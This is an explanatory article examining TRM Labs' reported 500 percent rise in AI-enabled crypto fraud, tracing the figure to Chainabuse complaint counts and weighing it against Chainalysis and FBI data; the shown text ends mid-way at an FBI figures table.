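# The TRM Labs Report of a 500 Percent Rise in AI-Enabled Crypto Fraud

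## What TRM Labs reported, and the background needed to read it

TRM Labs is a San Francisco company that traces cryptocurrency payments for police forces, regulators, banks and crypto businesses. In January 2026 it reported that AI-enabled scam activity had risen by roughly 500 percent, or about sixfold, over the past year. An AI-enabled scam is broadly a fraud that uses generative AI to produce text, images, voice, video or code. Such scams may use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that write and converse in ordinary language, or deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, images or audio that imitate a person.

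The 500 percent figure appears in half a sentence in the scams chapter of TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), published on 28 January. The report gives no method or base count for the figure and omits it from the key takeaways at the front, which mostly cover Russian sanctions evasion and large hacks. TRM Labs' blog post summarising the report, *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, mentions only "a sharp rise".

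The 500 percent figure made headlines through a second publication, TRM Labs' *How AI is Changing the Scale and Speed of Crypto Fraud*. Its web page shows only the date of the last revision, 1 April 2026, but TRM had published the article by 26 February, when Cryptopolitan's *Crypto scams powered by AI soar 500%, TRM Labs reports* (2026) quoted from it.

The report and the article do not quite match. In January, TRM estimated that about $35 billion was sent to crypto fraud schemes in 2025, but the article puts scam volume at about $30 billion without explaining the change. The article also defines AI-enabled fraud more broadly, including software for testing stolen passwords and planning laundering routes. It presents the 500 percent figure alongside TRM's $158 billion total for all illicit crypto in 2025, most of which was related to sanctions. Quinn's *AI Fraud Surges 500% as Criminals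 Supercharge Operations* combined the two figures and reported "more than $150 billion lost".

### The company and its interest in the finding

Esteban Castaño and Rahul Raina moved to San Francisco in 2018 to start TRM. The company sells software that lets investigators follow money from one blockchain to another and lets exchanges and banks screen customers' payments for links to crime. Its main rival, Chainalysis, had a four-year head start, according to *Crypto crime-fighting startup TRM Labs notches $1 billion valuation* (Schwartz, 2026). TRM caught up partly by tracking many cryptocurrencies when Bitcoin dwarfed the rest. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, began using TRM alongside Chainalysis to avoid depending on a single supplier. By September 2026, more than 600 government agencies and private institutions in 75 countries used TRM, according to TRM Labs (2026).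 The company also runs Chainabuse, a public website where victims and others report scam addresses.

TRM sells tools against fraud, so it gains when buyers believe that fraud is growing, and it has used the 500 percent figure to promote its business. On 4 February, a week after the report, it announced $70 million of new investment at a valuation of $1 billion. Ari Redbord, its head of policy, cited the figure to Fortune for its story about the deal, called the problem "a civilization-level threat" and added that "we're building the company for that moment". On 25 March, TRM Labs (2026) cited the figure again when launching an AI assistant for investigators. In September, Roberts (2026), in *TRM Labs valuation doubles to $2 billion*, reported that Castaño now regarded AI as "a second growth engine for our business", with annual recurring revenue close to $100 million. A month later, TRM launched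 Ardence, a platform it markets for fighting AI-enabled crime.

None of this makes the number wrong. TRM holds data that few outsiders have, and officials at the IRS and the FBI told Schwartz that they rely on firms of its kind. The company also publishes less alarming figures. It estimates that the illicit share of crypto activity fell from 1.3 percent in 2024 to 1.2 percent in 2025. But its commercial interest matters for the growth rate because nobody outside the company can check that rate without the counts behind it, whereas a detective can check a traced payment against an exchange's records or a confession.

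### How a crypto payment works

A blockchain is a record of payments that anyone can read, with matching copies kept on many computers. Each entry shows a sum moving from one address to another. An address is a string of letters and digits that works much like an account number, except that the record attaches no name to it. Whoever has the secret key to an address can spend the funds held there. A wallet is the software or device that stores these keys, and one wallet can control many addresses.

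A victim usually begins at an exchange, a company that sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money and, if it follows the rules, checks its customers' identity. Suppose the victim buys $5,000 worth, pastes in an address that the scammer supplied and presses send. Computers on the network check that the funds are available and that the right key has signed the payment, then add it to the record. This takes seconds or minutes. The exchange can refuse or delay the payment before it leaves, but once the payment is in the record, nobody can remove it. A bank can often recover a disputed card payment from the merchant, but a victim who sent cryptocurrency gets it back only if the scammer returns it or someone with authority over a later stop on its route intercepts it there.

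Most scam money moves as stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The largest is USDT, issued by Tether. TRM Labs found that stablecoins made up about 84 percent of payments into verified frauds in 2025, up from about 70 percent in 2024. Stablecoins suit fraud because the victim sees a familiar dollar amount, and the scammer gets something that holds its value and that exchanges nearly everywhere accept. The drawback for the scammer is that the issuer can often freeze them.

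### How analysts tie an address to a scam

Attribution means linking an address to a real person, group or scheme. It normally starts with a source outside the blockchain, such as a victim's complaint, a court filing or a sanctions notice, which supplies one address. Analysts then look for other addresses under the same control. They might find that one payment drew on several addresses at once, which suggests a single owner, or that money from dozens of victims ends up at the same address. Software does much of this grouping, and TRM Labs' *AI’s Role in Blockchain Intelligence* describes programs that link thousands of scattered wallets to one organisation. Analysts also trace the money to an exchange where someone cashed it out, because the exchange may have a name on file. TRM Labs' *How Does Blockchain Intelligence Help Prevent Scams and Fraud?* explains that some systems also flag addresses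 nobody has reported yet if their behaviour matches that of known scams.

Scam inflow, the dollar figure in most reports of this kind, is the total received by the attributed addresses. TRM's count of all illicit activity covers five blockchains (Bitcoin, Ethereum, TRON, Binance Smart Chain and Polygon). It leaves out addresses that TRM has not tied to crime, laundering of the proceeds, and crimes in which the victim paid in ordinary money that the criminal later converted to crypto. The company therefore calls its total a floor. According to Thomson Reuters, the FBI counts what victims report, while forensic firms count what they can prove on the blockchain. That description only partly fits TRM, which describes $23 billion of its $35 billion for 2025 as verified and bases the other $12 billion on complaints from the public.

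These estimates can also change long after the year has ended. Thomson Reuters found that an FBI figure of $16.6 billion for 2024 was 55 percent higher than TRM's estimate, which puts TRM's estimate at about $10.7 billion. In January 2026, TRM gave $38 billion for the same year. Newly attributed addresses can explain some of the increase, and TRM may also have widened what it includes. A growth rate based on such totals therefore depends a good deal on when someone calculates it.

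AI-enabled scams are also hard to count because a payment to a scammer who used a chatbot looks the same as a payment to one who typed every word. Analysts have to learn about the AI from evidence other than the payment.

### The main kinds of scam, and the compounds

Investment frauds accounted for 62 percent of the scam inflow that TRM Labs recorded for 2025. The most elaborate is pig butchering, also called romance baiting or financial grooming. The name refers to fattening an animal before slaughter. A stranger contacts the victim, often through a dating app or a message that seems meant for someone else, and builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages. The stranger then brings up an investment that has supposedly done well. The victim deposits money on a fake trading site, sees invented profits grow, and is told to pay "taxes" or fees when trying to withdraw them.

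Ponzi and pyramid schemes rely less on a close relationship with the victim. The organisers promise steady returns, pay early investors out of later investors' deposits, and disappear when new money runs short. TRM estimates that such schemes took in about $6.1 billion in 2025, 49 percent more than in 2024, and that 13 of them received over $100 million each. One, Treasure NFT, took in about $800 million and spread widely in India and Pakistan.

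In a fake giveaway, a celebrity appears to promise that anyone who sends cryptocurrency will get back more than they sent. Scammers used to run these from hijacked or lookalike social media accounts, and many now add a deepfake video, often of Elon Musk. Task scams target people looking for work. The victim sees a balance grow as they do trivial jobs, such as writing reviews or clicking on advertisements, and then has to pay a deposit or fee to withdraw wages that do not exist. Losses per person tend to be smaller, so the scammers target more people.

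Impersonation covers calls and messages that claim to come from a tax office, a law firm, an exchange's support desk or the victim's employer. Most of the other scam types also involve impersonation, and the types are getting harder to separate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that Chainalysis made the same observation, finding that romance and investment scams now often include impersonation or a technical attack on the victim's wallet.

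Much pig butchering comes from scam compounds, many of them in Southeast Asia. These are guarded sites where large numbers of workers run online frauds in shifts. Some of the workers are held captive. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes crime syndicates that traffic thousands of people into forced labour and make them cultivate victims by text. In October 2025 the US Department of Justice indicted Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate called Prince Group, alleging that he directed such compounds across Cambodia, and the US seized 127,271 bitcoin in the case. Some compounds also use AI. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that worked with the Associated Press, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines who used an LLM-based translation tool for more than 100 languages.

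### TRM's argument about AI

TRM Labs starts from the fact that this kind of fraud takes many workers, which is why scam compounds exist. The workers have to be awake when the victim is, write in the victim's language and remember what the invented lover has already said. In its February article, TRM lists what a large operation had to organise: trained operators, script libraries, recruits who spoke different languages, shift rotas and quality control. Each of these limited how many victims a gang could work on at once. TRM says generative AI lifts all these limits at once. An LLM drafts and translates the messages and can keep up hundreds of conversations with a consistent memory and tone, while other tools produce the face, the voice and the fake investment site. Fraud then grows with computing power rather than headcount, and a small group can attempt what once took a compound. TRM adds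 that this improves the scammers' margins.

The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) quotes Redbord's August summary of the company's thesis: "AI has not invented new crimes. It removed the constraints on old ones." In TRM's view, AI does not hide the money either. The payments still appear on a public record, and most of the funds eventually reach an exchange or a stablecoin issuer.

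TRM's own survey of crime types, published the same month, fits this picture fairly well. The company rated the use of AI as "mature" in scams, which depend on persuading people, "emerging" in hacking and ransomware, and barely begun in drug markets. In ransomware, where criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment, TRM Labs saw them using AI from choosing the target through to negotiating, but not for laundering the ransom.

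Redbord made a bolder claim in 2025, telling a House committee that AI was "creating entirely new categories of criminal threat", including deepfake extortion and autonomous laundering (*Testimony of Ari Redbord*). The later claim, that AI mostly speeds up familiar frauds, has better support, since every scam in the January report is of a type that predates generative AI. If the later claim is right, the familiar defences (warnings to customers, delays on suspicious payments, freezes) are still appropriate and mainly need to get faster.

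TRM reported a sixfold rise in AI-enabled activity, but its total for money sent to fraud schemes fell slightly, from $38 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. If labour was what limited scammers, and AI has removed that limit, the total should have risen. TRM attributes the fall to reporting, saying that victims come forward weeks or months late and that most never do, out of embarrassment or because they see no hope of getting the money back. That may well turn out to be right, since TRM's estimate for 2024 has risen considerably since it was first made.

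## What the 500 percent figure counts

The 500 percent figure almost certainly measures complaints, counting how many people reported a scam involving AI to TRM's public website. The scam total measures money, so it can fall slightly even as complaints about AI-enabled scams rise sixfold. TRM did not explain what the figure counts in either of the publications that spread it. The evidence comes from the company's testimony to legislators and from TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), an August survey that rated the use of AI in each kind of crime.

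### A percentage without a count

In its January report, TRM Labs wrote of "AI-enabled scam activity rising by roughly 500% over the past year" and immediately moved on to what language models and voice cloning can do. The report's note on method covers only the dollar value of illicit payments, so it does not explain how TRM identified AI-enabled scams or which twelve months it compared.

In the later article, TRM Labs goes slightly further and describes AI-enabled fraud as crime that uses AI to "automate, personalize, and scale deceptive activity". This conveys the general idea but is too vague to determine which cases count. For example, it is unclear whether the term covers a scammer who translates one message with a chatbot, or one whose fake trading site has an AI-generated logo.

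The word "activity" also leaves the unit of measurement unclear. It could mean complaints, separate schemes, blockchain addresses or dollars, which can grow at very different rates. TRM Labs' *AI-enabled Fraud* includes a case where these measures differ widely. A Chainabuse user reported losing money in June 2024 to a YouTube giveaway featuring a deepfake Elon Musk. TRM looked up the address and found that several victims had apparently paid into it within about 20 minutes, probably while the stream was live. The scammers took in at least $5 million between March 2024 and January 2025. If two more victims of that stream had filed reports, the number of reports would have tripled with no new scheme and no additional money stolen.

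A rise of 500 percent means the final amount is six times the starting amount. It is easy to mistake this for a fivefold increase, which is a rise of 400 percent. The percentage also doesn't show how many cases there were, since increases from 10 to 60 and from 10,000 to 60,000 are both rises of 500 percent.

The phrase "over the past year" is equally vague. TRM used it or a close variant with the same 500 percent figure in January, March and April 2026. A figure recalculated each time for the latest twelve months would normally have changed a little, so TRM was probably repeating a single calculation.

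### The link to Chainabuse

TRM Labs' written testimony to legislators, *TRM’s Ari Redbord Testifies Before New York State Senate Standing Committee*, cites Chainabuse as the source for the 500 percent increase. Redbord represented the company at the hearing in Albany on 4 March 2026, according to the transcript of the New York State Senate's *Current Patterns in White-Collar Crime and Fraud* (2026).

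Redbord repeated the figure in April to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release *Tech, Telecom Leaders Sound Alarm on Rising Cyber-Enabled Financial Crime* (2026) dates the hearing to the week ending 24 April. The written testimony, TRM Labs' *TRM’s Ari Redbord Testifies Before House Committee on Homeland Security*, again credits "data from Chainabuse" and narrows the subject to scams that use generative AI. Neither statement gives the number of reports or the dates.

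TRM Labs had already published a Chainabuse figure with dates. It wrote that reports of scams using generative AI were 456 percent higher from May 2024 to April 2025 than in the same months a year earlier, after rising 78 percent in the earlier year. Redbord gave both numbers to a House Judiciary subcommittee in July 2025 as evidence that scams were perhaps the most widespread criminal use of AI.

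For every 100 reports of generative-AI scams in 2022–23, there were 178 in 2023–24 and, after a further rise of 456 percent, about 990 the following year. Reports thus reached about 9.9 times their 2022–23 level in two years, and most of that growth came in the second year.

The most likely explanation of the 500 percent figure is that TRM rounded the older figure of 456 percent to the nearest hundred, or repeated the same count over a slightly later period. This is an inference, since TRM has not connected the two numbers in any of these publications. But both come from Chainabuse, each covers one year, and the April testimony describes the scams in nearly the same words that accompanied the older figure.

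TRM's later data make it unlikely that the company found a new sixfold rise during 2025, although that would suit a report about that year better. Reports had already reached 9.9 times their 2022–23 level by April 2025, and another sixfold rise would have brought them to about 59 times that level. Yet in August 2026 TRM Labs put the growth from 2022 to 2025 at roughly 13 times. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the August figure is for AI scams as a share of all scam reports. Even so, the total number of scam reports would have had to more than quadruple for both to be true.

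If the inference is right, the rise is from an earlier period than most readers would suppose, since eight of the twelve months from May 2024 to April 2025 fall in 2024. The January report encourages readers to compare the figure with the $35 billion that TRM estimates for scams in 2025. That comparison would then match a complaint count for one period with a dollar total for another.

### How the claim changed as people repeated it

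In mid-2025, TRM wrote that *reports* of generative-AI scams had risen, but by January 2026 it was writing that scam *activity* had risen. This is the most important change to the claim, and TRM itself made it. Reports are evidence of activity, but TRM estimates that only about 15 percent of victims come forward. If that share grew to 20 percent, reports would rise by a third even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

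Some journalists had already made the same inference. The Well News (2025), covering the July 2025 hearing, wrote that "crime using artificial intelligence" had risen 456 percent between May 2024 and May 2025. The figure compared the number of scam reports in two twelve-month periods, but the article presented it as growth in crime generally between two dates. The article also quotes TRM's head of policy and, in the next paragraph, calls Chainabuse a "cybercrime reporting company" without mentioning that it is a website TRM runs. A reader would have taken the two for independent sources.

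DL News' *Crypto fraud and digital extortion surge as cybercriminals use AI* attributes the 500 percent increase to Redbord in a sentence that does not name the figure's source, Chainabuse. Without that detail, a reader could not guess what TRM had counted.

The largest distortion was Quinn's report of "more than $150 billion lost", which evidently came from TRM's $158 billion total for all illicit crypto. By TRM Labs' breakdown, about $93 billion of that went to sanctioned entities and jurisdictions, including $72 billion involving A7A5, a stablecoin pegged to the Russian rouble. A Russian importer who pays a supplier in A7A5 may be evading sanctions, but the payment is not a fraud loss. Scams made up 22 percent of the $158 billion.

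Quinn also wrote that AI-enabled fraud had helped push the total to a record. TRM's figures do not support this. The total rose by more than $90 billion between 2024 and 2025, while the amount that went to scams fell slightly. TRM attributes the increase to sanctions, large hacks and its improved ability to identify addresses.

### What a victim can and cannot report

TRM Labs' August survey contains the best evidence on how to read counts of this kind, because it separates scams that involved AI from reports that only mention it. Mentions of AI in scam reports had risen about 25-fold since 2022, but reports in which AI formed part of the scam had risen about 13-fold. The rest of the increase came from victims who had used ChatGPT or a similar tool to look into a scam they had already encountered. Their reports mention AI even though the scammer may not have used it.

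TRM says the two sources each account for about half of the increase. That split is possible if nearly all the references in 2022 concerned scammers' use of AI. This is plausible, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. In that case, for every reference in 2022 there were later 25, 13 about scammers and 12 about victims doing research.

TRM has not said whether the 456 percent figure, or the 500 percent figure after it, went through the same filter. It described the older count as one of "genAI-enabled scams", which suggests that the count excluded cases where the only AI involved was the victim's own chatbot. But it did not explain whether these scams were identified by a box ticked by the person filing the report, by staff reading each report, or by software searching for words such as "deepfake".

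Even the filtered count includes what TRM calls AI-branded lures, which are scams that pretend to sell AI, such as a trading bot that supposedly never loses. Of the crypto scams with a working website in August 2026, 17 percent claimed to sell AI products, making this the third most common pitch after foreign-exchange schemes and fake exchanges. These scams don't need to use any AI. The "bot" can be a web page with invented numbers, much like the fake trading sites that scammers had long been building. A Chainabuse report from November 2023 describes a scam that both used AI and pretended to sell it, with a deepfake Musk recommending an "AI-powered" trading platform.

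The opposite error comes from victims who never notice that a scammer used AI. An odd hairline or a mouth that lags behind the voice can reveal a deepfake, and victims of a celebrity giveaway often learn afterwards that the video was fake, but a well-written message has no such signs. TRM Labs notes that AI-written text has historically been harder to detect than deepfakes, and deepfakes are the kind of AI scam that people report most. A count of complaints will therefore include the Musk videos but miss many of the chats. In New York, Redbord said the 500 percent surge reflected, among other things, "adaptive scripts" that respond to a victim's hesitation. It is hard to see how a victim could report these as AI, because a patient human scammer responds to hesitation too.

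For this reason TRM Labs calls its share of AI-related reports "a conservative floor". That is fair for the share at any one time, if we set aside the AI-branded lures. If 3 percent of reports describe AI in the scam, the true proportion is probably higher. But the growth rate isn't necessarily a floor, because it also depends on whether victims have become better or worse at noticing AI, and either is possible.

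Public awareness of generative AI probably rose. According to TRM, the technology reached 53 percent of the US population within three years of ChatGPT's launch. The FBI and Europol also ran campaigns to warn the public about it. A victim who wrote "fake video" in 2022 might write "deepfake" in 2025. But the tools have improved too, so a victim who would have spotted a face-swap in 2023 may not spot one now.

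Suppose a reporting site receives 20,000 scam reports in one year and 24,000 in the next, and reports of scammers using AI go from 100 to 600. Reports of AI use would rise 500 percent, while scam reports overall would rise 20 percent.

| Invented figures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All scam reports | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Reports about scams that really used AI | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Portion of those victims who noticed and mentioned the AI | 10 percent | 30 percent |
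| Reports that mention the scammer's AI | 100 | 600 |
| Those reports as a share of all reports | 0.5 percent | 2.5 percent |

A press release could truthfully announce a 500 percent rise in reports of AI-enabled scams, even though 39 out of every 40 reports in the second year would still contain no mention of a scammer using AI. Scammers' use of AI has only doubled, and the remaining factor of three in the sixfold rise comes from victims getting better at spotting it. If scammers' use of AI had not grown at all, the same change in awareness would have raised the count from 100 to 300, a rise of 200 percent.

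The published figure could also understate the growth. If, in the same example, scammers' use of AI had grown sixfold, to 6,000 cases, while better tools cut the share of victims who noticed it to 5 percent, the site would have received 300 such reports, and the published growth would be half the real growth. Nobody outside TRM can tell which version is closer to the truth. A first step would be to read a random sample of reports from each year and count how many describe something like AI without naming it.

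In August, TRM switched from counting reports that involve AI to measuring their share of all reports, which solves one problem. If Chainabuse becomes better known, it will receive more reports of every kind, and the number that involve AI will rise even if scammers change nothing. Dividing by all reports removes that effect. The share rose 13-fold from 2022 to 2025, an average of about 135 percent a year, which is fast but well below 500 percent.

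TRM's text gives only the multiple by which AI's share of the complaints grew. The share itself would be more useful, because a 13-fold increase could mean that AI went from 0.1 percent of complaints to 1.3 percent and is still rare, or that it went from 5 percent to 65 percent and now appears in most of them.

TRM seems to have recognised some of these difficulties. The survey's chapter on scams does not include the 500 percent figure. In its answers to common questions, the company explains that growth in dollars is hard to attribute to AI, because the largest scams by value are not advertised as AI. It therefore prefers to "anchor on report counts rather than a single headline percentage". This sensible preference supports reading the earlier 500 percent as a rise in the number of reports.

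### The Adoption Index

The August survey had its own headline figure. TRM stated that criminals' adoption of AI had surged "40% year on year", and The Block reported a 40 percent rise in AI adoption in crypto crime over the past year. This figure comes from a scoring exercise and is not directly related to the 500 percent figure.

TRM scores scams, hacking, ransomware and the drug trade from 0 to 100 on three pillars. Prevalence is the share of known activity that shows some link to AI. Lifecycle breadth is how many of five stages criminals use AI in: targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cash-out. Sophistication ranges from simple generated text and pictures, through deepfakes, to systems that act on their own. TRM combines the three into one weighted score, but its note on method doesn't give the weights.

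The pillars explain some results that a simple count would miss. Drug sellers use AI for product photographs and logos, but TRM found no evidence that they use it to make drugs, launder money or cash out. The drug trade therefore scores low on breadth, no matter how many photographs sellers generate. Scammers, by contrast, use AI across nearly their whole operation.

Much of the scoring depends on judgement, however. Where TRM cannot measure the use of AI directly, its specialists choose the score, and they also review the other scores. Prevalence in scams presumably depends partly on the same victim reports, with the same uncertainty about what victims notice. TRM scores each year separately and counts a capability only if a dated source shows that it existed by then. This guards against hindsight, but years in which more people were looking for criminal AI and writing about it will tend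 to score higher.

The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026, an increase of 93 percent over two years. This is equivalent to 39 percent a year, since the square root of 54/28 is 1.39. TRM's "40% year on year" is close to this annualised rate, so it appears to be a two-year average rather than a measured change between 2025 and 2026.

A percentage rise in such a score is hard to interpret. The score combines how common the AI is, how advanced it is and how many stages it reaches, so a rise from 28 to 54 does not mean that criminals use AI twice as much. The scale also stops at 100, so the index could not grow by 40 percent a year for another two years, which would take it to about 106.

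TRM also sorts the scores into three stages, called horizon, emerging and mature, names it had already used in the July 2025 testimony. Redbord told Congress then that AI use is possible but not yet operational in the horizon stage, and that criminals use AI tools alongside human operators in the emerging stage. In the mature stage, "AI dominates criminal activity". He said no kind of crime had fully reached that stage, but TRM placed scams there thirteen months later.

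Part of that promotion comes from a change in the definitions. In August 2026 TRM Labs defined horizon as "nascent", emerging as "active and growing" and mature as "embedded and scaled". These definitions are easier to meet. AI can be embedded in a scam operation that people still run, whereas under the 2025 definition it would have to dominate. According to the survey, scam compounds still depend on a large trafficked workforce, and replacing those workers with AI would be a significant shift that has yet to happen. By the standard that Redbord gave Congress, scams would probably still count as emerging. The drug trade would move up, because sellers already post AI-generated photographs, which makes their use of AI more than a possibility.

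### Two figures for losses

TRM did publish two growth rates in dollars, and both are steeper than any in the complaint counts. By August, after less than eight months, reported losses from deepfake scams in 2026 were 263 percent higher than the total for 2025, or about 3.6 times as large. Reported losses from AI scams more broadly rose about 400-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

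TRM warned that the 400-fold rise started from a tiny amount, depended on one outsized report, and indicated only the direction of change. An increase from $10,000 to $4 million would also be 400-fold, and one wealthy victim's loss could produce it. With numbers like these, the growth rate mostly reflects how small the first quarter's total was.

TRM gave no such warning about the 263 percent figure, which it listed among the key takeaways at the front of the survey. The Block repeated the figure from there. It may have the same weakness, because the outsized report from the second quarter would count toward both figures if it concerned a deepfake, the kind of AI scam people report most. TRM gives no dollar amounts for either figure, so readers can't calculate how much of the rise would remain without that report.

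## What other counts of AI-enabled fraud show

TRM's counts depend on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. Its main rival, Chainalysis, avoids this problem by tracking what scammers buy. If a gang paid for deepfake software in cryptocurrency, the payment appears on the blockchain whether or not any victim noticed the deepfake. The FBI also relies on victims, but its first count of AI-related complaints, published in April 2026, includes the base numbers that TRM left out.

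### Following payments to AI vendors

Chainalysis starts with AI vendors, many of them Chinese sellers on Telegram who offer face-swap software, deepfake tools and LLMs to scammers. It identifies the blockchain addresses where they take payment, then looks for payments from addresses it has already attributed to scams. It then compares how much money the scams that paid a vendor took in with how much the rest did.

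If a fake trading site had received $2 million from victims and one of its addresses had once sent $300 to a face-swap seller, the whole operation, including the $2 million, would go into the AI group.

The results appear in the *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), which Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence gave to the Senate Committee on Aging on 14 January.

| | Scams with a visible link to an AI vendor | Scams without one | Ratio |
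|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The daily figures adjust for the fact that scams that have run longer have had more time to collect money. A few giant scams can pull up an average but have little effect on a median, the middle value when the scams are ranked. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that scams with a visible link to an AI vendor are bigger and busier than the rest.

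According to Burns Koven's testimony, the extra transfers indicate that "AI is enabling scammers to reach and manage more victims simultaneously", and the extra money suggests that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive.

The claim about reaching more victims is plausible and fits TRM's argument that LLMs free a gang from the limits of its staff. The claim about persuasion has less support. If AI persuaded victims to hand over more, each payment should tend to be larger. But the linked scams took in 9.3 times as much per day through 9 times as many transfers, so the amount per transfer was about the same. This comparison is rough because one ratio uses medians and the other uses averages. Greater persuasiveness could also increase the number of transfers by getting more of the people contacted to pay, but contacting more people would have the same effect.

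### Whether AI caused the difference

A gang that is already large may be more likely to buy AI tools, because it has more money to spend, more workers to equip and more victims asking for a video call. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about what the software did for the gang.

The vendors' customers probably differ from other scammers in further ways. They pay Chinese sellers in cryptocurrency, so many of them presumably belong to the organised networks behind the scam compounds, while the comparison group includes every other scam Chainalysis has found. Size also affects detection, because Chainalysis is more likely to spot a payment to a vendor if it knows 500 of a gang's addresses than if it knows three.

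To see how large this selection effect can be, suppose there are 1,000 gangs, 100 large and 900 small, and AI tools have no effect on their revenue.

| Invented figures | Large gangs | Small gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 900 |
| Revenue of each gang, with or without AI | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Gangs that paid an AI vendor | 60 | 45 |
| Gangs that did not | 40 | 855 |

The 105 gangs that paid a vendor take in $322.5 million, an average of about $3.1 million each. The other 895 take in $627.5 million, or about $700,000 each. The gangs with AI seem to earn 4.4 times as much, although the software added nothing to their income. These numbers were chosen to reproduce Chainalysis's gap, and other choices would give a smaller or larger one, but they aren't extreme. Comparing large gangs only with other large gangs would make the gap disappear, and the testimony includes no such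 comparison.

Burns Koven's other figures make a causal reading even harder. According to the testimony, scams that use phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake websites, are "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A longer Chainalysis article carried by Asia Times estimates that some phishing kits cost less than $500. If such a kit really multiplied a scam's revenue by 688, a scammer earning $1,000 a month could buy one and earn $688,000, and it would be hard to explain why any scammer didn't use one.

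The more likely explanation is that people who buy phishing kits run larger campaigns. The average payment to a scam with a kit was only four times the usual size, so these scams received about 172 times as many payments. In one campaign that Asia Times describes, scammers posing as a toll-road operator sent 330,000 text messages in a single day. Besides the fake websites, they needed phone numbers and a way to send the texts. The 688-fold figure reflects the whole campaign, of which the kit was one of the cheaper parts.

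The same gangs may well buy phishing kits, social media accounts and AI tools together. If so, some of the difference in revenue that Chainalysis associates with AI could come from the other purchases. AI also has the smallest difference of the three, at 4.5 times the revenue, so if all three comparisons showed cause and effect, AI would be the least useful of these purchases.

Another error makes AI's effect look smaller. Burns Koven acknowledged that many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, which leave no trace on a blockchain. Others presumably use free chatbots. Chainalysis puts all of these scams in the group without a visible link, so it is comparing known AI users with a mixture of users and non-users. Suppose all gangs are the same size and AI doubles a gang's revenue from $500,000 to $1 million. If half the gangs in the second group use AI undetected, that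 group will average $750,000, and the comparison will show a gain of a third instead of a doubling. AI could therefore matter more than the 4.5-fold gap suggests, though the selection effect seems likely to be the larger error.

Chainalysis could test this with data it already has, because every blockchain payment carries a date. It could compare the change in each gang's daily revenue after its first payment to an AI vendor with the change for gangs that were equally large at the time and bought nothing from AI vendors. The comparison would not be conclusive, since a gang might buy software just as it was about to hire more people, but it would control for differences in size that existed before the purchase.

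Like TRM, Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. In the testimony, the company asks Congress to have regulators encourage the use of advanced fraud-prevention technology and names its own product, Alterya, as an example. Retellings also tend to omit the caveat about traditional payment channels. Infosecurity Magazine quoted both of Chainalysis's explanations in full but left out the caveat.

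### The estimate of 60 percent

Eight months earlier, Chainalysis had estimated that 60 percent of the money victims sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who used AI, up from a little more than 20 percent in 2024. The estimate appeared in a company blog post of 28 May 2025, which Jakobson reported on in *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year*.

Jakobson wrote that the *number* of successful AI scams had risen by almost 200 percent. The two percentages do not support that, because they measure AI users' share of the money, which rose by about 200 percent, from about 20 to 60 percent. One very large gang that started using AI could raise that share considerably while adding only one to the number of AI scams.

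To calculate a share like this, an analyst has to decide which scams use AI and then add up everything those scams received. For example, a scam compound might take in $10 million a year. One of its teams uses face-swap software on video calls with victims who send a total of $500,000, while the other teams type their messages themselves. AI played a part in 5 percent of the compound's revenue, but an analyst who links the whole operation to AI would count all $10 million as AI-enabled.

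Counting the whole $10 million makes sense for an investigator who wants to know how much money flows to gangs with deepfake software. But it is a poor measure of how much money AI helped to steal, and it exaggerates change, because the compound's contribution to the total jumps from nothing to the full $10 million once the team buys its software. If every gang tried a chatbot once, the share would reach 100 percent. Chainalysis expects something close to this. Burns Koven told the Senate that virtually all scams would soon involve AI "to some degree". If that happens, a share calculated this way will not help tell scams apart.

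Because the money is concentrated in large scams, 60 percent of the money can also come from far fewer than 60 percent of the scams. At the averages in the January testimony ($3.2 million for scams that use AI and $719,000 for others), scams that use AI would take in 60 percent of the money if they were about a quarter of all scams, and 20 percent if they were one in 19. These figures are only illustrations, since Chainalysis may have identified AI users differently in May.

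Jakobson's article does not explain how Chainalysis identified AI-enabled scams, but it lists the tactics the company had in mind: deepfakes, phishing bots, fake trading platforms, voice cloning and impersonation. Scammers built fake trading platforms and impersonated officials long before generative AI, so the count may include scams that did not use AI unless Chainalysis looked for evidence of it in each case. The examples also include platforms that advertise a nonexistent AI trading algorithm. Scammers can run these without any AI, as with TRM's AI-branded lures.

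If the test included payments to vendors, the growth from 20 to 60 percent could partly reflect better identification of vendors' addresses. Identifying one more vendor's address could add dozens of its customers to the AI-enabled count at once. Burns Koven's testimony did not repeat or update the 60 percent estimate.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints from the public through its website and publishes the totals each year. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in the centre's nearly 25-year history to have a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

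| FBI figures for 2025 | Total | Related to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2 percent |
| All reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3 percent |
| Investment fraud complaints | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0 percent |
| Investment fraud losses | $8.649 billion | $632 million | 7.3 percent |
| Complaints involving cryptocurrency | 181,565 | 7,623 or 8,712 | 4.2 or 4.8 percent |
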